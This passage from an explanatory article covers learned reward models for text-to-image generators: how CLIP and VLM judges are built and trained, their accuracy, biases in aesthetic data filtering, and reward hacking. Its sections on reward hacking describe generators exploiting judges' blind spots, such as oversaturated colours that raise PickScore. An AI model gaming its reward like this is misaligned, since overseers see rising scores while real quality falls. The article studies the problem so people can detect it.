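# Learned reward models in computer vision: optimising image generators, sorting data, and reward hacking

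## What a vision reward model is and what it is used for

A vision reward model is a neural network that takes an image or video, usually with its text prompt, and returns a number predicting how people would judge how good it looks, how well it fits the prompt, or a mixture of the two. Developers use these scores to sort training images, compare image generators, pick the best of several outputs, and train generators to produce higher-scoring outputs. A well-known problem with training on the score is that the network's predictions contain errors, so a generator trained for long enough can end up making pictures that the network overrates.

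Developers train such a network because nobody has a formula for whether a picture is good, though formulas exist for some other tasks in computer vision.

### Tasks with a known measure

In object detection, a program draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and names them. Software can grade the results by comparing them with correct boxes drawn by human annotators. One standard grade is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a detector finds the objects and assigns more confidence to its correct boxes than to its wrong ones. In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) trained vision models on grades of this kind. The model first learns to imitate the human annotations. Then it samples two answers for the same photograph, a reward function grades both, and an update makes the first answer more likely if it scored higher than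 the second and less likely if it scored lower. This is a version of REINFORCE, an old reinforcement learning rule that needs only the grade itself, so nobody has to work out how a small change in the answer would change the grade.

Pinto and colleagues wanted to improve mAP, but they could not train on it directly because it scores a whole dataset and does not split into scores for single photographs. They instead used a substitute score that counted the real objects matched by the predicted boxes and subtracted 0.3 for each duplicate box, and they taught the model its confidence values separately. On COCO, a standard collection of annotated everyday photographs, mAP rose from 39.2% to 54.3%. They also plotted mAP beside the substitute score throughout training and found no significant divergence between the two.

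Pinto and colleagues' experiment on colouring grey photographs is closer to the problem of judging pictures. A grey car may have been red or green, and models that only imitate real photographs tend to produce faded colours. They therefore wrote a "colourfulness" reward by hand, which multiplies the share of pixels with a vivid colour by a measure of how varied the hues are. Tuning on this reward made the pictures more vivid, but the formula measures only colour, so a purple lawn would not lower the score. The paper warns that a model may exploit weaknesses in the definition of its reward.

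### Why the judge is learned

An image generated from a text prompt has no single correct answer, since a prompt such as "a fox reading a newspaper in the rain" has countless good renderings. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) contrasts this with mathematics and programming, where a correct answer can serve as the reward. Software can still check parts of the prompt. An object detector can look for the fox, and text-recognition software can read the headline, but no such checker covers whether the picture is pleasant to look at. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes using programmed checks where a deterministic checker exists and learned preference scores elsewhere.

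Fréchet inception distance (FID), the best-known of the older automatic measures, compares the statistics of large sets of generated and real images. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that FID leaves out human preference and cannot choose between single images because it needs a whole dataset. The generator's training objective does not measure human preference either. It approximates likelihood, roughly how probable the model makes its training images, and *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) notes that optimising likelihood more strictly often makes the images look worse.

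Xu and colleagues call human evaluation the touchstone for judging generated images, but it is slow and expensive, and training a generator this way requires a judgement on every image it makes. Researchers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a network to predict how people would judge other images. Most of the collected judgements are preference pairs, which consist of two outputs for the same prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred.

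### What the judges are built from

Many early reward models started from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions, then updates the networks to raise the similarity between the embeddings of the $N$ true pairs and lower it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each picture was compared with more than 32,000 wrong captions as well as its own.

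The similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a picture and a prompt is therefore a rough score for how well they fit, and it requires no human ratings. It was not designed to measure attractiveness. The LAION aesthetic predictor, a widely used scorer, adds a linear model on top of CLIP's picture embedding and fits it to 176,000 human ratings. It does not use the prompt. PickScore and HPS, two other common scorers, are versions of CLIP trained further on human preferences between pictures.

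Newer judges tend to start from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. A VLM can score pictures without extra training. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give the model a picture, ask whether it is a good image of the prompt, and take the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. Developers can also add an output layer to a VLM and fit it to preference pairs. A third option is a rubric reward, a score built from answers to explicit questions. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, use a language model to break the prompt into yes/no questions. A VLM then answers the ones that apply to the picture, and the score is the fraction of "yes" answers. Commercial developers have also moved to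 VLMs. According to the *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), that image generator's developers replaced a CLIP judge with VLMs, the largest of which has more than 20 billion parameters.

### Scoring pictures that already exist

The simplest use of a reward model is to sort data. Image generators learn from collections too large for people to check by hand, and many of the pictures are blurred, ugly or badly captioned. *WeLM-Image* (2026) trained an aesthetic scorer on pairwise judgements by people or models and ran it over a pool of 0.6 billion images. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) used a VLM to score every text-to-image training picture on qualities such as sharpness, composition and fit to the prompt, and discarded those with low scores. Sorting affects the generator only indirectly, through the examples it learns from.

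The same network can serve as an evaluation metric. Two generators make pictures for the same prompts, and the one with the higher average score is judged better. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bias at the End of the Score* that this assumes a higher score means a better generator. The assumption is weakest when one of the generators was trained on that score, because the training would raise its score whether or not its pictures improved. A fair comparison needs a held-out judge, a person or model whose verdicts were not used in training.

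A reward model can also select among newly generated images. In best-of-$n$ selection, the generator makes $n$ images for one prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. This leaves the generator unchanged but requires computing $n$ images for each one delivered. A more aggressive variant also leaves the generator's parameters unchanged, but adjusts its random starting noise step by step to raise the score.

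### Changing the generator itself

Developers train the generator to score higher so that the extra computation is done once, rather than at every request. How this training works depends on how the generator makes a picture. Most current generators are diffusion or flow models, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces both back to one idea. During training, a program gradually adds random noise to real pictures until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse this process. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, with the prompt as an extra input. Each pass removes a little noise, and the coarse layout emerges before the fine detail.

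Flow matching, one common form of this, fits in a few lines. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) gives the standard recipe. Take a real picture $x$ and a sample of noise $\epsilon$, and blend them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,x$$

At $t=0$ the blend is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the clean picture. The straight path between them has constant velocity $x - \epsilon$. The network takes only the blend $x_t$ and the time $t$ as input, and learns to predict this velocity. Many different pictures could produce the same blend, so the best prediction is an average of their velocities. Generation starts from new noise at $t=0$ and follows the predicted velocity in small steps until $t=1$.

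In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible next actions in the current state. Black and colleagues treated the diffusion generator as a policy. The state is the prompt, the step number and the half-finished picture, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner picture. The reward is zero at every step until the last, when the judge scores the finished picture. This framing helps because many reinforcement-learning algorithms require exact probabilities. Nobody can compute the exact probability that a diffusion model assigns to a whole picture, but with the usual samplers, each denoising step is a draw from a simple bell-shaped distribution, so its probability is easy to compute.

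Policy optimisation then means changing the generator's parameters $\theta$ so that the expected reward rises. Su and colleagues write the usual goal as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,c)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term averages $r(x,c)$, the judge's score for picture $x$ and prompt $c$, over the generator's outputs. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the outputs of the trained generator $p_\theta$ drift away from those of a reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the generator before this training, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Some methods backpropagate the judge's gradient into the generator, while others use only the scores of sampled pictures.

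A reward model used to sort photographs scores images that were made without its influence. In policy optimisation, the generator is trained to produce images that score higher, so it can learn to exploit any mistake in the score.

### Proxy reward, true objective and reward hacking

The judge's score is a proxy reward, a quantity that training raises as a stand-in for the true objective. Here, the true objective is the quality that people would see in the picture. The score can rise without that quality improving.

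Suppose a generator's pictures differ only in colour saturation, on a scale from 0 to 10. People's ratings peak at 6, and they dislike garish pictures even more than dull ones. The reward model learned from photographs with saturation between 3 and 6, where people always preferred the more colourful of two pictures, so it adds 15 points for every step of saturation.

| Saturation | People's rating (true objective) | Judge's score (proxy reward) |
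|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 45 |
| 4 | 70 | 60 |
| 5 | 85 | 75 |
| 6 | 90 | 90 |
| 7 | 85 | 105 |
| 8 | 70 | 120 |
| 9 | 45 | 135 |
| 10 | 10 | 150 |

This judge would pick the preferred picture every time on new photographs from the range it knows. Suppose a generator that starts at 3 is then trained on the judge's score. Up to 6, the pictures and the score both improve. Past 6, the pictures turn neon, but the score keeps rising at the same rate, so the training log shows only a steady climb from 45 to 150. The values in the middle column can only come from asking people.

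The range beyond 6 is over-optimisation, where the proxy reward still rises while true quality declines. Excess colour is the judge's blind spot, a defect that it fails to score as people would. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study of language models, connects the effect with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed the core idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. Selection can also lead to over-optimisation. If the generator in the example occasionally makes a picture at 9, best-of-$n$ with a large enough $n$ will find it and return it to the user.

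How much harm this does depends on what happens to true quality after its peak. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The table shows the strong form, because people's ratings fall after their peak. Had they stayed at 90 from saturation 6 upwards, the extra training would only have wasted computation.

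Reward hacking is the broader term, and its definitions differ in where they draw the line. In work on image generators it usually means that a generator raises the proxy reward by exploiting the judge's errors while the true objective stalls or falls. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) has a blunt version: the scores go up, yet people find the images worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, and theirs concerns what could happen. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that it ranks in the opposite order from the true reward:

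$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. A generator at saturation 6 and another at 7 are enough to make the invented judge hackable, even if the actual training run stops safely at 5.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more strictly, counting a policy only when its true reward is lower than that of the policy it started from. A generator that stops at 8 does not meet this definition, because people rate its pictures at 70 and rated the original's at 45. But its rating has fallen 20 points from its peak, so it would count as reward hacking if the baseline were the best version during training instead of the original model.

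## How a vision reward model is trained and how accurate it is

Developers train a reward model by adjusting a network until it gives the preferred image in each pair the higher score. They differ in whom they ask for preferences, what instructions they give those people, and which network they start from. On one of the hardest recent benchmarks, the best models agree with people on about three-quarters of pairs, compared with half for random guessing.

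### Collecting the preferences

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who wanted the images for themselves. In its web app, a user types a prompt, receives two images, and clicks on the better one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user chooses again. Users get no list of criteria and judge by whatever they had in mind when they wrote the prompt. To keep out careless data, the researchers capped the number of choices per user and banned people who judged unreasonably fast. The training set had 583,747 examples from 4,375 users.

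For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues instead hired annotators through a data company and trained them with a written guide. An annotator first categorises the prompt and flags any problems with it, then rates each image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and finally ranks all the images from best to worst. The guide sets out trade-offs for when the criteria conflict. Each prompt came with four to nine images, and a ranking of nine contains up to 36 pairs, so 8,878 prompts produced 136,892 pairs. The instructions can change which image wins. A striking but disturbing picture may rank low under a harmlessness rule, while a Pick-a-Pic user who wanted something disturbing would click on it.

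The Human Preference Dataset (HPD) has used both kinds of judge. Its first version recorded which of four images users picked, and its second, HPDv2, had ten annotators per comparison. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) extended the dataset to 1.17 million comparisons in a third version, HPDv3. Annotators chose between two images based on aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, with no fixed standard for weighing these. To qualify, they had to match professional artists' judgements on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. HPDv3 also includes good photographs from the internet, to represent the top of the quality scale, and choices that users of the commercial generator Midjourney made among their own images.

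People often disagree about such pairs. Xu and colleagues found that two annotators picked the same image only 65.3% of the time. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 59.9% for HPDv2 and 76.5% for HPDv3, though some of that rise may come from HPDv3's wider range of quality, which makes many pairs easier to judge. From their annotators' pairs, they kept only those with a confidence level above 95% for training. This gives cleaner labels but leaves few closely matched pairs for training the network.

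### From pairs to a score

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The network gives image $x_1$ a score $r_1$ and image $x_2$ a score $r_2$, both for the same prompt $c$. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first image depends on the difference between the scores:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

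If the person preferred image $x_w$ (the winner) to image $x_l$ (the loser), the loss for that pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c)$$

If the network gives two images scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula predicts a 69% probability that a person will prefer the first image. If the person does prefer it, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. If the person chooses the other image, the loss is $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$. Training raises the score of the chosen image and lowers the score of the rejected one. The size of the loss gradient for each score equals the probability that the network gave to the rejected image, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so surprising choices change the network more.

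The loss depends only on the difference between the two images' scores. Adding 100 to both scores would leave it unchanged, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The two images in each training pair also share a prompt, so the data don't directly determine how a picture of a fox should score against a picture of a kitchen. A developer who averages scores over many prompts is relying on those scores being comparable across prompts.

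If people split 69 to 31 on a pair, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by 0.8, so the gap can reflect how divided people are. If every label for a pair favours the same image, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the network learns to make very confident predictions.

Two of the projects adjusted the formula to account for uncertainty. Kirstain and colleagues gave tied images a target of 50% each, which pulls their scores together. Ma and colleagues had the network output a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score, then averaged the Bradley–Terry probability over the possible scores of both images. A wide spread moves the prediction towards 50%. In their tests, this method raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's pairs but only from 76.3% to 76.9% on their own pairs.

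### What different designs can and cannot detect

This loss can train any network that outputs a score. Network designs differ in how much information from the image and the prompt they use to compute that score.

The design that needs the least compute is a linear layer on CLIP's image embedding, as in the LAION aesthetic predictor. It can respond to the general look of a picture, but it doesn't take the prompt as input, so a beautiful picture of a dog scores well even if the user asked for a fox.

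Kirstain and colleagues made PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP on Pick-a-Pic, which took less than an hour on eight GPUs. Its score is the inner product of the text and picture embeddings, multiplied by a learned constant. PickScore and HPSv2, which was trained on HPDv2, compare the picture with the prompt only after CLIP has compressed the picture into one list of numbers without using the prompt. If the prompt asks for a red cube on top of a blue one and the picture embedding does not record which cube is on top, the comparison cannot recover that detail. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RubricRM* that CLIP-based scores are weak on this kind of detail. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often ranks a better-looking picture above CLIP's choice, sometimes even when the better-looking picture is less faithful to the prompt.

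ImageReward starts from BLIP, another network trained on pictures and captions. BLIP combines the picture and prompt earlier than CLIP does, using cross-attention to let each word of the prompt draw on different parts of the picture. A small network then computes the score. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, BLIP reached 65.1% accuracy and CLIP 63.0% with the same amount of preference data. ImageReward overfitted quickly and worked best when they froze 70% of its layers.

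HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters, and adds a small network that outputs the score. Its accuracy on HPDv3's test pairs was 76.9%, compared with 63.5% for a CLIP model. Size seems to matter at least as much as the type of network, because a two-billion-parameter version of the same vision-language model reached only 66.3% on those pairs and did worse than CLIP on the three other test sets. Ma and colleagues shrank the training images to fit 448 by 448 pixels. Fine defects in a larger picture, such as a malformed letter in small print, can disappear at that size.

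VQAScore, which uses a VLM's probability of answering "Yes" as its score, needs no preference data. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) found in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* that it agreed with people on 58.3% of text-to-image pairs, compared with 50.4% for a small VLM from the same family prompted to compare the two images directly. Unlike a written verdict, which only picks a winner, the probability is graded, but it does not show which part of the picture lowered the score.

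### Judges that write before they score

Some newer judges write out an assessment first. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, trained an eight-billion-parameter VLM to comment on faithfulness to the prompt, physical and visual quality, and any text in the image, with a fourth heading for edited images that covers faithfulness to the original. It gives each heading that applies a score from 1 to 4. Ordinary preference data contain no written reasons, so Wang and colleagues had a larger VLM produce them in three steps:

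1. The larger model receives both images, the prompt and the human choice, and writes a justification for that choice.
2. It then receives the justification without the human choice and has to work out which image won. About 72% of the justifications pass this check, and the rest are thrown away.
3. The smaller model learns to write the remaining justifications and scores without access to the human choice.

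When Wang and colleagues trained the same small model on justifications that the larger model wrote without being told the answer, its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 was 57.4% instead of 64.2%. The check in the second step tests only whether a justification leads to the right winner, so one that mentions a defect that isn't in the picture could still pass.

Kan and colleagues built RubricRM, a judge that also writes its own criteria. Given a prompt and two images, it lists criteria with weights that add up to 1, scores each image from 0 to 4 on every criterion, and adds up the weighted scores. For the prompt "a fox reading a newspaper in the rain", the weights might be 0.5 for the reading, 0.2 for the rain and 0.3 for the quality of the rendering. If image A scores 4, 1 and 3, and image B scores 2, 4 and 4, A wins by 3.1 to 3.0. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the same scores would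 make B win by 3.2 to 2.8. Because the rubric is written out, a developer can see that the weights decided the result, which a single score would hide.

Kan and colleagues also used a larger model, which was shown the human choice, to help write their training examples, and discarded any whose total scores contradicted that choice. Training on these examples raised accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 66.9% to 70.3%, and reinforcement learning on the scores for each criterion raised it to 72.0%. They caution that the smaller model may inherit the larger one's biases, and that a rubric may not reflect what actually caused a decision. Writing commentary also doesn't improve how the VLM processes the image, so if that processing misses a sixth finger, the commentary will probably miss it too.

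### Preference labels without annotators

*Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), which presents image and video generators, builds preference pairs without human annotators. It uses three kinds of image: outputs from the generator after its first, broad training; outputs after further training on a small set of carefully chosen images; and the chosen images themselves. Any two images of different kinds can form a pair, labelled on the assumption that each kind is better than the one before it.

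They trained a seven-billion-parameter VLM on these pairs. It receives two images and their description, and learns to answer "Yes" if the first is better and "No" otherwise. The reward is the probability of "Yes":

$$R(x_1, x_2, y) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid x_1, x_2, y)$$

where $y$ is the description. When the developers later trained the generator on this reward, they placed its new image first and a real image from the chosen set second, so the generator earned more the more often its image would beat the real one.

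The labels cost almost nothing, and the developers report very good results from them. But each label records where an image came from, and no person has checked that the image labelled as better really is. A network can get these pairs right by recognising the texture that an early version of the generator leaves behind, whether or not people care about that texture. The developers did see overfitting. As training went on, the judge's scores on new pairs bunched into a narrow range, which made it harder to distinguish images by score. The developers chose the version from step 1,300 by watching the spread of the scores.

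### How often the judges agree with people

Accuracy here means the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the image that people preferred. In 2023, Xu and colleagues reported 65.1% for ImageReward on their own test pairs, compared with 54.8% for plain CLIP. Two of their annotators agreed with each other about as often as ImageReward matched people's preferences. Kirstain and colleagues reported 70.5% for PickScore and 68.0% for human experts, and described PickScore as superhuman. The experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, had to guess what a stranger had wanted from a prompt, so the result reflects the difficulty of that guess more than anyone's skill at judging images. The test also gave half a point for some ties, so random guessing would score 56.8%.

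Those test pairs came from generators much weaker than current ones. Hu and colleagues built Multimodal RewardBench 2 from the outputs of newer generators, such as GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4. They first had nine VLMs compare each pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair, and the researchers removed those on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. That left 1,000 text-to-image pairs that are fairly clear to people but hard for models. Agreement among the annotators on these pairs is 95.3%, partly because the researchers had removed the disputed ones.

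The older judges do badly on this benchmark. Hu and colleagues measured accuracies of 51.0% for plain CLIP similarity, 54.0% for ImageReward, 54.7% for HPSv2 and 58.6% for PickScore. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose VLM from Google, reached 74.4% with only a prompt to compare the images. The researchers suggest that the older judges were trained on images from earlier generators and lose accuracy on newer ones.

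In August 2026, Kan and colleagues ran newer judges on the same pairs and on a second benchmark, GenAI-Bench (2024). Because GenAI-Bench contained mismatched images and wrong labels, they had three experts label its pairs again and kept only the pairs where all three agreed with the original label.

| Judge | Type | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | GenAI-Bench, checked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Fine-tuned CLIP | 55.0% | 78.1% |
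| PickScore | Fine-tuned CLIP | 57.6% | 79.2% |
| HPSv3 | VLM with a score output | 60.2% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | General VLM, prompted | 67.5% | 74.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General VLM, prompted | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| RubricRM (9B) | VLM that writes a rubric | 72.0% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General VLM, prompted | 74.4% | 84.8% |

PickScore is ten points behind GPT-5.4 on the newer pairs but five points ahead on the older ones from GenAI-Bench, most likely because those images are closer to the ones PickScore was trained on. Accuracy therefore depends on the images as well as the judge, so a developer needs a figure measured on images like those the judge will score.

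Accuracy also depends on the prompt. The supplement to the conference version of *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports that all the judges did worst on prompts from WISE, which test world knowledge. Accuracy on these prompts ranged from 47% to 66%. A judge that lacks the knowledge to work out what an image should show is unlikely to detect that the image is wrong.

### Richer pictures with lower scores

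Some errors are systematic. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, a 2025 conference paper, Ba, Zhang and colleagues found that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP can give lower scores to images with more in them. They used the same generator to make one set of images from short prompts and another from versions of those prompts that a language model had enriched. The average CLIP score fell from 0.340 with the short prompts to 0.326 with the enriched ones, and ImageReward's fell from 0.955 to 0.914. The score from the aesthetic predictor, which does not use the prompt, rose from 6.56 to 6.78.

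Ba and colleagues explain this with a rough formula for what CLIP similarity measures. Let $I(t)$ be the amount of information in the text, $I(v)$ the amount in the picture, and $I(v;t)$ the amount they share. Then

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\, I(v)}}$$

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain picture that captures 3 of them and adds 6 of its own contains 9 units and scores $3/\sqrt{4 \times 9} = 0.5$. A richer picture that captures all 4 and adds 21 contains 25 units and scores $4/\sqrt{4 \times 25} = 0.4$. The second picture follows the prompt better but scores lower, because details the prompt didn't mention reduce the score. The formula is more an analogy than a derivation, but it fits how CLIP learns, by matching each picture to a caption that leaves out most of the picture.

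The effect, which Ba and colleagues call a "paradox", is small for the judges trained on preferences. PickScore's average dropped only from 22.034 to 22.012. Ba and colleagues also assumed, without asking people to vote, that the images made from enriched prompts were better, and they built a training set on that assumption. Each triplet in the set contains the losing and winning images of a Pick-a-Pic pair and a third image, made from an enriched prompt, that they ranked first by definition. Their new judge picked the third image over the winner every time, but its accuracy on the pairs that people had actually judged was 65.0%, well below PickScore's 74.8%. The difference between its two results suggests that the judge had partly learned to recognise which generator made the image.

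Ten annotators compared images from the original generator with images from a version trained on the new reward model, and they preferred the trained version's images 70.9% of the time. People do seem to like the richer style, even if the score that rewards it is a poor guide to their other preferences.

### Test accuracy and images made to score high

A more accurate judge usually makes better choices among a few images. Hu and colleagues had several VLMs pick the best of eight outputs and found a strong correlation (above 0.8) between a judge's accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of its picks. When GPT-5 made the picks, the image generator FLUX's score on a separate test rose from 73% to 79%.

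However, the average accuracy overstates how reliable a judge is in this role. Choosing among outputs and training a generator on its own samples both involve comparing images from the same generator, which tend to resemble each other. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. Repeating the question hardly helps. When Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts, the GPT and Gemini judges they tested gained about one point and the Qwen judges gained nothing. Most of the mistakes must therefore be ones the judge makes repeatedly, and a generator in training can learn to produce images that trigger them.

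Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can also differ in how well they work as training rewards. RationalRewards and Qwen3-VL-32B, a general VLM four times its size, score 64.2% and 64.1% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, yet Wang and colleagues got better results from RationalRewards with every generator they trained. They attribute this to its steadier scores, since the general model can give quite different scores to two images of similar quality. For image editing, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *EditScore* that using even a 72-billion-parameter open VLM directly as the reward often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Their own judge writes its reasoning before each score, and they average the scores from several runs to reduce noise.

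PickScore can be accurate on a test set yet unreliable when used to optimise images. It was the most accurate of the existing scoring models on the test that Ba and colleagues ran, at 79.0%. When they trained a generator on it, the generator's average PickScore rose from 22.03 to 22.72, but its colours became distorted. Its colour score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts and colours against the prompt, fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness without training anything. They used PickScore to select the best image over several rounds, starting each round from the previous winner, and ended up with oversaturated images that no longer matched their prompts. Ordinary generators rarely produce colours that extreme, so a test set made from their images would contain few examples that could reveal the error.

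## Sorting training data with a reward model

Sorting existing images exposes fewer of a reward model's errors than training a generator on its score, but those errors still affect the generator's training data. Developers sort data in three main ways. They keep only the images that score above a threshold, label each image with its score and train on all of them, or use a judge to separate successful attempts at a task from failed ones.

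### Keeping images above a threshold

In August 2022 LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, released the best-known collection of this kind. It started from LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web images with their captions. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes the selection. The LAION aesthetic predictor, a linear model, scores an image $x$ from its CLIP embedding $e(x)$:

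$$s(x) = w \cdot e(x) + b$$

An image enters the collection if $s(x)$ reaches a chosen threshold. LAION fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to people's ratings of other images on a scale from 1 to 10. The first version used only 5,000 ratings. The second used 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, about 250,000 rated photographs and a smaller set of rated logos. Schuhmann tried more complex networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better, but he kept the linear model because he thought it ranked the most appealing images highest.

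He then ran the predictor over the 2.37 billion images with English captions.

| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of the English-captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 removes 98% of the remaining images. The team behind Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, trained its first version on the images scoring 5 or higher. Researchers often fine-tune generators on the much smaller collection of images scoring 6.5 or higher.

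### Where the aesthetic ratings came from

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits the predictor and traces the ratings used to train it through blog posts, code repositories and an unlisted video. About 60% of the rated images are photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language photography contest site, where they received an average of about 210 votes each. Another 34% are AI-generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active supplied 87.4% of the ratings. The remaining 6%, the logo set, had 18 raters. The typical image in these two smaller sets has a single rating.

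The ratings also measure different things. Contest voters compare a photograph with others on the same theme, and photographs on unpleasant themes such as fear tend to get lower votes. The AI enthusiasts rated each image on its own. A model fitted to both treats a 6 from a contest as equal to a 6 from an enthusiast. It also learns only from the average vote, which hides disagreement. In the contest data, photographs with widely spread votes tended to be unconventional.

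To find out what the predictor favours, Taylor and colleagues first compared the captions of images scoring at least 6.5 with those of the whole 4.5 collection. For each word or group of related words $w$, they computed the pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{score} \ge 6.5)}{P(w)}$$

This measure is zero if the word is as common in the high-scoring captions as in the whole collection, and positive if it is more common. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of the identity terms tested, and appeared in 15,706 of the high-scoring captions. Captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to be filtered out. Only 102 of the high-scoring captions mentioned "gay", 20 "lesbian" and 9 "transgender". Captions mentioning Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were more likely to stay in than chance would predict, and those mentioning Jews or Muslims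 were less likely. Captions are an imperfect record of who is in a picture, since people seldom write "white" when captioning a photograph of a white person. The comparison also leaves out images that had already failed the 4.5 threshold.

Next, the researchers scored 249,351 images of objects in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and 177 scored 6.5 or higher. These included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. None came from the Egyptian, Islamic, Greek and Roman, or ancient West Asian departments, or from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

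Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a preference for Western and Japanese art, but part of the gap probably comes from the type of object photographed. The predictor gives low scores to photographs of three-dimensional objects, including European ones. The museum's European sculpture and decorative arts have a median score of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Only one of the 37,709 European images reached 6.5. The museum's departments differ in both culture and medium, so these figures cannot separate the two effects.

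Their third dataset, 81,444 images from the online art encyclopedia WikiArt, avoids much of this problem because it consists mostly of paintings by Western artists. The predictor strongly favours realistic scenes. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of the images but 73% of those scoring at least 6.5. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached that score. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but to only one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479.

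The 6.5 threshold is extreme. The first Stable Diffusion used 5, but the museum scores suggest that this would also remove many images. In 15 of the 19 departments the median score is below 5, so at least half of the images in each would fail. The four exceptions are European paintings, photographs, drawings and prints, and a private collection given to the museum. The audit covered only the data, not how much the filter changed the images Stable Diffusion generates.

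### Filtering by how well the caption fits

Filters that don't measure beauty can also skew a dataset. LAION-5B and DataComp, a benchmark for methods of building datasets, both use CLIP filtering to remove image-text pairs whose text does not describe the picture. The filter keeps a web image if its CLIP embedding is similar enough to that of its caption. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's raw pool, kept the 30% with the highest similarity, and compared the pass rates of different groups.

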